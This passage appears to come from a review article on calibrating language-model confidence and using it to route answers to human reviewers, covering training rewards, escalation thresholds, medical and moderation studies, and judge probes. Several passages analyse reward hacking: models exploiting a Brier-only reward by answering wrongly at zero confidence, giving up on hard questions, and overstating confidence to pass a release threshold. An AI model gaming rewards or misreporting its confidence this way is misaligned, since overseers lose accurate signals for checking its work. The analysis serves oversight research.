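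A "no" always earns one point, while a "yes" earns 2p on average, so the best policy is to say "yes" when p is above 0.5. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. But on a question where p is below 0.5, it has no incentive to improve unless it can raise p above 0.5.

ESMA makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. The researchers measured the result with a type-2 d', computed from how often the model said "yes" when its answer was right and how often it said "yes" when its answer was wrong.

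| Model | Type-2 d' before | Type-2 d' after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Barrett and colleagues' objection to this version of d' applies here because the criterion moved: Llama answered "yes" to 15% of questions before training and 58% afterwards. The AUROC of the probability of "yes" doesn't depend on the criterion. It rose to about 0.75 in all three Qwen models, and the 3B model started at 0.60. The 1.5B model gives the cleanest comparison because its accuracy hardly changed.

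Park and colleagues note that the trained 3B model scored higher than GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). Those two models answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, so their few errors were probably on different, harder questions, and the scores are not directly comparable.

### Calibration rewards in reinforcement learning

A Brier penalty alone is a poor reward for a model that also chooses its answers. If the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is correct, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy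 fell almost to zero.

Damani and colleagues add one point for a right answer, a method they call RLCR. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so the model should choose its best answer and state its true chance of being right. The balance between the two terms matters. With a doubled Brier penalty, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found this pattern on a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs removed.

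| Reward | Right, easy | Right, medium | Right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit, and a model scores better by giving up whenever p is below about 0.65. This incentive doesn't always change the model's behavior. With the doubled penalty, accuracy barely fell on one set of mathematics problems but dropped nearly to zero on a harder set.

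The next table shows how RLCR performed in the study by Damani and colleagues. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. "New tasks" are six sets of questions that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Training and confidence measure | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
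| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, and its stated confidence was very well calibrated. However, the answer probability of the model trained only for correctness ranked answers slightly better. Fitting a calibration temperature to that probability might have given similar results on HotpotQA with much less compute, but RLCR had a clear advantage on the new tasks.

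The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped that analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Ma and colleagues dispute the claim that a model can be calibrated without losing accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was 4.3% less accurate with RLCR than with their own method, which applies one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens. Their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and cut the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. They also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, but they hold accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration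 error, which leaves out that getting more answers right also reduces overconfidence. With a squared error, this effect outweighs the conflict whenever confidence varies less between attempts than correctness does.

The measured loss of accuracy is better evidence than the proof, because the proof describes the best possible model and training may not reach it. Tan and colleagues also saw accuracy fall by one to two percentage points on their harder mathematics set with the same reward as RLCR, while Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss in mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%).

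### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Training usually improves calibration on new tasks, but by less than on familiar ones. RLCR's ECE on new tasks is 0.21, which is half the base model's but seven times RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in its different answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right, but on new tasks the total was often higher.

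Steyvers and colleagues also found smaller gains on medical, legal and misconception questions. They then tested a second skill, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this skill or stating confidence as a number didn't reliably improve the other. If both tasks drew on one internal signal and training improved that signal, training on one task should have improved the other. The training may instead have taught the model to report the signal in one format. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

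The effect of ESMA training also appeared in a different answer format. When Park and colleagues allowed the trained 3B model to reply "I don't know", its choice to answer or decline matched whether it was right 78% of the time, up from 60%. They also taught a 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only real trivia. Type-2 d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge rather than on how familiar a question looks. But they had trained it on half of the fictional questions, and it answered about half correctly. If the test covered both halves, the model could have done well by recognising the questions it had seen.

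Gemma 3 4B's results on MMLU are harder to interpret. After the unplanned training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54% to 77%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much, and Cacioli used a different program to read each model's answers. Only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 replies were readable, so the control can't show what caused the gains.

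### Rewarding a model for being certain

Some training methods need no answer key because they use the model's own certainty as the reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy in the token probabilities, so the model learns to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards self-certainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes self-certainty as a comparison between the model's token probabilities and a reference distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

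Training for certainty can raise accuracy and damage calibration at the same time. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, and the leading answer is right on 80% of them. If the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Training for certainty pushes every leading probability towards 1, and accuracy rises to 80%. But the model goes from being slightly underconfident in its leading answers to being certain of all of them, including the 20% that are wrong. Always taking the leading answer would have given the same accuracy without training.

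*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that entropy rewards are informative only if the model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness. It warns that even then, training may eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning. The model can also become certain without solving the problem. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a small Qwen model trained to minimise entropy eventually produced the same character whatever the prompt. Self-certainty rewards improved performance without this collapse.

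A calibration temperature can't restore differences between answers once training has removed them, so a study of such training should report the AUROC of the margins as well as ECE.

Training can also make token probabilities less extreme. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. On distributions the models hadn't seen in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, and the models gave more varied replies to requests such as "name a random city". Some became worse at arithmetic. In these tasks the prompt determines the right probabilities, whereas a model answering a factual question has to learn from its record of right and wrong answers how much probability to give its answer.

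## Using confidence signals to decide what people should check

Few organisations that use a language model can afford to have people check every answer. They can instead release the answers that are probably right and send the rest to a person. To do this, they need to set a confidence threshold based on what checks and errors cost.

### The escalation rule

Suppose that checking an answer costs c, that releasing a wrong answer costs e, and that the person who checks always gets it right. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs (1 − p) × e on average. Releasing is cheaper than checking when this is less than c, which means

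p > 1 − c/e

If a check costs 2 and an error costs 20, a person should check any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. Releasing an answer with a 95% chance costs 1 on average, which is less than the check, while releasing one with an 80% chance costs 4. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. *READY or Not* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's work on when a classifier should reject a case.

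For a two-option question, a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so an answer needs a margin of at least 2.2 at a temperature of 1. At a calibration temperature of 4.1, the value fitted for GPT-4o, the minimum is 2.2 × 4.1, or about 9. If a company used 2.2 for that model, it would release answers with only a 63% chance of being right, at an average cost of 7.4 each.

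Human reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer reaches the right answer with probability r, a check costs c + (1 − r) × e on average, and the threshold falls to r − c/e. With the same costs and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.85. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated review for an environmental classifier that was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Sending 44% of cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy to 91.3%, while a 95% accurate reviewer raised it to 93.6%. Review that lowers accuracy could still reduce the total cost if it prevents the most expensive errors.

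Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, an error would do harm e, and a check takes effort c, measured in the same units as harm. A check by a perfect reviewer then has an average net benefit of (1 − p) × e − c. If c is 2, checking an answer with a 60% chance of being right and an error harm of 10 has a net benefit of 2. Checking one with a 95% chance and an error harm of 200 has a net benefit of 8, so a reviewer with time for only one should check the answer with the higher confidence. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking answers by this net benefit and also considering whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. In its own test, with enough capacity to check 20% of answers, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but that result depends on the benchmark's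 assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

A company could let the model decide when to ask for help, but models' thresholds for doing so vary widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while two models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. Qwen3.5-9B made almost perfect decisions after it was fine-tuned to calculate the expected cost, but the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model mainly had to do arithmetic. Without that figure, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

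### What checking half the answers achieves

Cacioli ranked models' TriviaQA answers by sequence log-probability and calculated the accuracy of the more confident half. Keeping only that half raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The next table converts these figures into counts for 1,000 answers, with people checking the less confident 500.

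| Model | Wrong, all 1,000 | Wrong, 500 released | Wrong, 500 checked | Right, 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 522 | 130 | 392 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 416 | 86 | 330 | 170 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 373 | 100 | 273 | 227 |

People would catch about three quarters of the errors or more by checking half the answers, but about one in six of the Llama instruct model's released answers would still be wrong. If each check costs 2 and each released error costs 20, the 500 checks would cost 1,000 and the 86 remaining errors 1,720. The total of 2,720 is well below the 8,320 cost of releasing everything, but above the 2,000 cost of checking everything. Half is too many to release because those answers average 83% accuracy, well below the 90% at which releasing an answer costs no more than checking it.

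The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by Dayan's measure of how informative their confidence was. Mistral's gain must therefore lie between Gemma's 17 points and the instruct model's 24, although a sentence left over from an earlier version of the paper says Mistral gained most. With four models, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

The gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve. If the base model's confidence were perfect, all 478 right answers would be in the released half, a gain of 48 points. Gemma's largest possible gain is 37 points. As a share of the maximum, the gains were 55% for the base model, 59% for the Llama instruct model and 47% for Gemma, so the base model no longer comes first.

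### Tests in medicine

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. Its system, Decision2Care, orders tests and makes a diagnosis by assigning a probability to every option at each step rather than writing text. It was right on 86.5% of 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. On the 49.3% where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time.

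That corresponds to 4 errors in the 269 confident cases and about 70 in the other 277. If each check costs 2 and each missed error costs 20, checking only the less confident cases would cost 634, compared with 1,092 for checking them all. These results depend on the mix of diseases, however. Appendicitis accounted for 148 of the admissions, and the system was right on 99.9% of them, so these cases may make up much of the confident half. It was right on only 46% of pneumonia cases, so a hospital that sees more pneumonia could probably release fewer diagnoses unchecked.

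Bao and colleagues traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. A diagnosis can be confident and wrong if a report is misleading or the system misreads it. Because a work-up takes about two seconds, a reviewer can remove one result, rerun the case and see whether the diagnosis changes. Leaving out two blood tests, lipase and amylase, lowered accuracy on pancreatitis by 54 percentage points.

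Other medical systems reach high accuracy only on a small share of cases. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), the most confident drug recommendations were exact matches 97% to 99% of the time, but they made up only 14% to 18% of all recommendations. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that its confidence cut the average error across all levels of selection from 0.247 to 0.013 on a medical image task. That average also falls when a model makes fewer errors overall, so the drop doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better confidence.

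Stated confidence did much worse on brain scans. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models whether each of 1,206 scan images from patients treated for brain tumours showed a tumour or gross abnormality. No threshold on any model's stated confidence gave a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold could keep Gemma-4-12B's answers for 24.4% of the images and each other model's answers for at most 2.5%. Some errors may have occurred because the labels were based on several types of scan combined, while each model was given only one type.

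Gemma's stated confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether it was right. Confidence averaged 97% for both right and wrong "tumour" answers, and about 90% for both right and wrong "no tumour" answers. A high confidence threshold therefore mostly selects "tumour" answers. Among the patients, 70% of the images were positive, and "tumour" was the more reliable answer.

The researchers also tested 2,682 images from healthy volunteers, on which every "tumour" answer counts as wrong. On these images, Gemma's confidence had a correlation of −0.82 with being right. The correlation changed sign between patients and volunteers for all eight models, although it was close to zero for some. A hospital that tested such a system on one group could therefore set a confidence threshold that selects wrong answers in another. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it doesn't change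 the order of the stated confidence values.

### Tests in content moderation and coding

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between the top two probabilities as a signal for sending content moderation decisions to people. They compared it with a regression-based predictor that combines token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the model had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. They estimated that a human check costs 64% as much as an error, so by the escalation rule, checking is worthwhile only if an answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

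The next table shows their results for GPT-4o mini on a text dataset. The published formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice, because it leaves out the error's cost and then also subtracts that cost. The last column counts the benefit once, using numbers of caught errors calculated from the published costs.

| Policy | Sent to people | Published cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
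| Release everything | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 331 | $132 | about $219 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | $38 | about $123 |

Only about 31% of the answers that the probability gap selected for checking were wrong, so checking them cost far more than it saved. About 68% of the answers that the learned predictor selected were wrong, which was just enough to justify checking them. The learned predictor's published saving over releasing every answer unchecked is 70%, but the corrected saving is about 3%.

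The learned predictor ranked GPT-4o mini's answers better than the probability gap did, with an AUROC of 0.935 compared with 0.836. The two were almost equal for GPT-4o. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the predictor did worse than the probability gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.683 compared with 0.752), even though Bachar and colleagues had trained it on examples from that set.

A coding agent's bad command can do damage before anyone reviews the result. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) scores each action before it runs. A small open model computes its own probability for each token in the agent's text, and a classifier trained on these probabilities blocks actions that are likely to fail. With Qwen3-Coder-480B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the rate of execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points and token costs by 14% to 19%.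 The method works without the agent's own probabilities, but it therefore measures how improbable the text is under the small model rather than how uncertain the agent is.

People also can't tell from a low score what to do next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) concludes that failure prediction should identify the cause of a failure. If one attempt failed by bad luck, running the agent again may be enough and costs less than having a person check the work, but the model will probably fail again if the task is too hard for it.

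### Probes for language models that act as judges

Developers often use language models as judges to decide which of two responses is better. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate whether a judge's verdict is right, so that a system could send doubtful verdicts to a person or a stronger model. Each probe takes as input the activations at the last token in a middle layer of the judge. They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes, using the Brier score as the loss.

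The table gives the ECE for Llama 70B as a judge. The probe's training examples came from the same collection as the first test set, while the other two sets were new to it.

| Measure | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was the best calibrated on the first two sets but not on RewardBench, where the judge was right 89% of the time and the probe's estimates were too low. Stated confidence looks good there partly because it is high and the test is easy.

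The probe was much less impressive at ranking verdicts. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581, against 0.580 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.712 for Qwen 32B but only 0.620 for GPT-OSS 20B, where a score based on raw logits reached 0.715. A probe with an AUROC near 0.58 can indicate that a judge is unreliable overall, but it won't identify many of the bad verdicts.

Radharapu and colleagues found that agreement among sampled verdicts was best calibrated at a temperature near 0.7. This finding does not apply to the probe. The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the compute needed to measure agreement among ten samples.

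### Which models' probabilities are available

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its logits, but how much of this information a commercial model provides depends on the company. Bachar and colleagues obtained the 20 most probable tokens at each step from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and three Gemini Flash models. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service among the interfaces that don't return log-probabilities. This is too broad for OpenAI, since Bachar and colleagues used three of its models, but the two teams may have had different models in mind.

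*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that stated confidence is the only measure available for many widely used models, including reasoning models. A company that relies on margins should therefore check that they are available for a new model before switching to it, even if the new model succeeds one that provided them. If the company has to use stated confidence instead, it will have fewer thresholds to choose from, because models state only a few different numbers.

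### How people respond to a model's confidence

Choosing which answers people should check helps only if they can judge those answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. The participants didn't see the model's internal confidence, which was the answer probability for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short answers. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

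| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The people who read the models' ordinary explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of internal confidence, whereas most ordinary questions produce high internal confidence.

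In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

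However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. A doubtful answer should therefore go to someone who can find the correct answer.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated signal. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use a simulated AI's confidence to judge whether it was right. Each person made 50 judgments and saw the outcome after each one.

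| Simulated confidence | Right, first ten trials | Right, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Confidence that was consistently too high or too low did little lasting harm. Reversed confidence, which was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, was much harder to learn to use, and 44% of the people shown it never did. Gemma's stated confidence on healthy brain scans was reversed.

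People would probably learn more slowly from a real language model. The simulated signal had a d' of 4, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.998, while the models in the first study had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Users also rarely find out right away whether an answer was right. Still, the experiment suggests that poor calibration is less serious than poor discrimination, since users can learn to adjust for poor calibration.

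General warnings mostly make people more cautious about every answer. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of using language models for health information reduced trust but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result for hedged answers. People accepted these answers less often without becoming more accurate, which in signal detection terms is a change in criterion but not in sensitivity.

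Explanations don't reliably help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they became more confident. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. The type of explanation made no difference.

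### Limits of confidence as an oversight signal

A system that sends people only low-confidence answers gives them no chance to find confident errors. People should therefore also check a random sample of the released answers. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one error in 95% of such samples. People have to repeat the check when the questions or users change, as the brain scan results show.

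Tasks with many steps need much higher confidence at each step. Suppose that an agent takes 20 steps, that any error ruins the result, and that errors are independent. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the whole task has an 82% chance. To reach 90%, each step needs a 99.5% chance, which for a two-option choice means a margin of 5.2 at a temperature of 1, or about 21 at a temperature of 4.1. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but an early misunderstanding can make every later step wrong even though each looks certain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks. Agents can also produce more code without any increase in the time people have to review it.

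Training can make a signal less reliable. Radharapu and colleagues warn that a judge may need a new probe after further training, because the information in its activations could change. The risk is greater if developers reward a model for passing the confidence check. Suppose a system releases any answer with a stated confidence above 90%, and the model gets one point for each released answer. On a question where it has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets nothing for stating 60% and a full point for stating 95%. A reward based on correctness and the Brier score removes this incentive to overstate confidence. Developers can use a probe or a margin only for monitoring, not as part of the reward, although ordinary training may still change the signal.

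A margin does not show why a model favours an answer. If a prompt tells a model to name the wrong planet, the model may give Venus a much higher logit than Mercury. That large margin will reflect the instruction rather than any belief about planets. A small margin isn't a sign of dishonesty, because an honest model should be uncertain about hard questions. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes might also miss a deliberately false answer, because the model's activations could differ in the two cases. Before using a probe to detect deception, researchers would have to test it on answers they know to be deliberately false.
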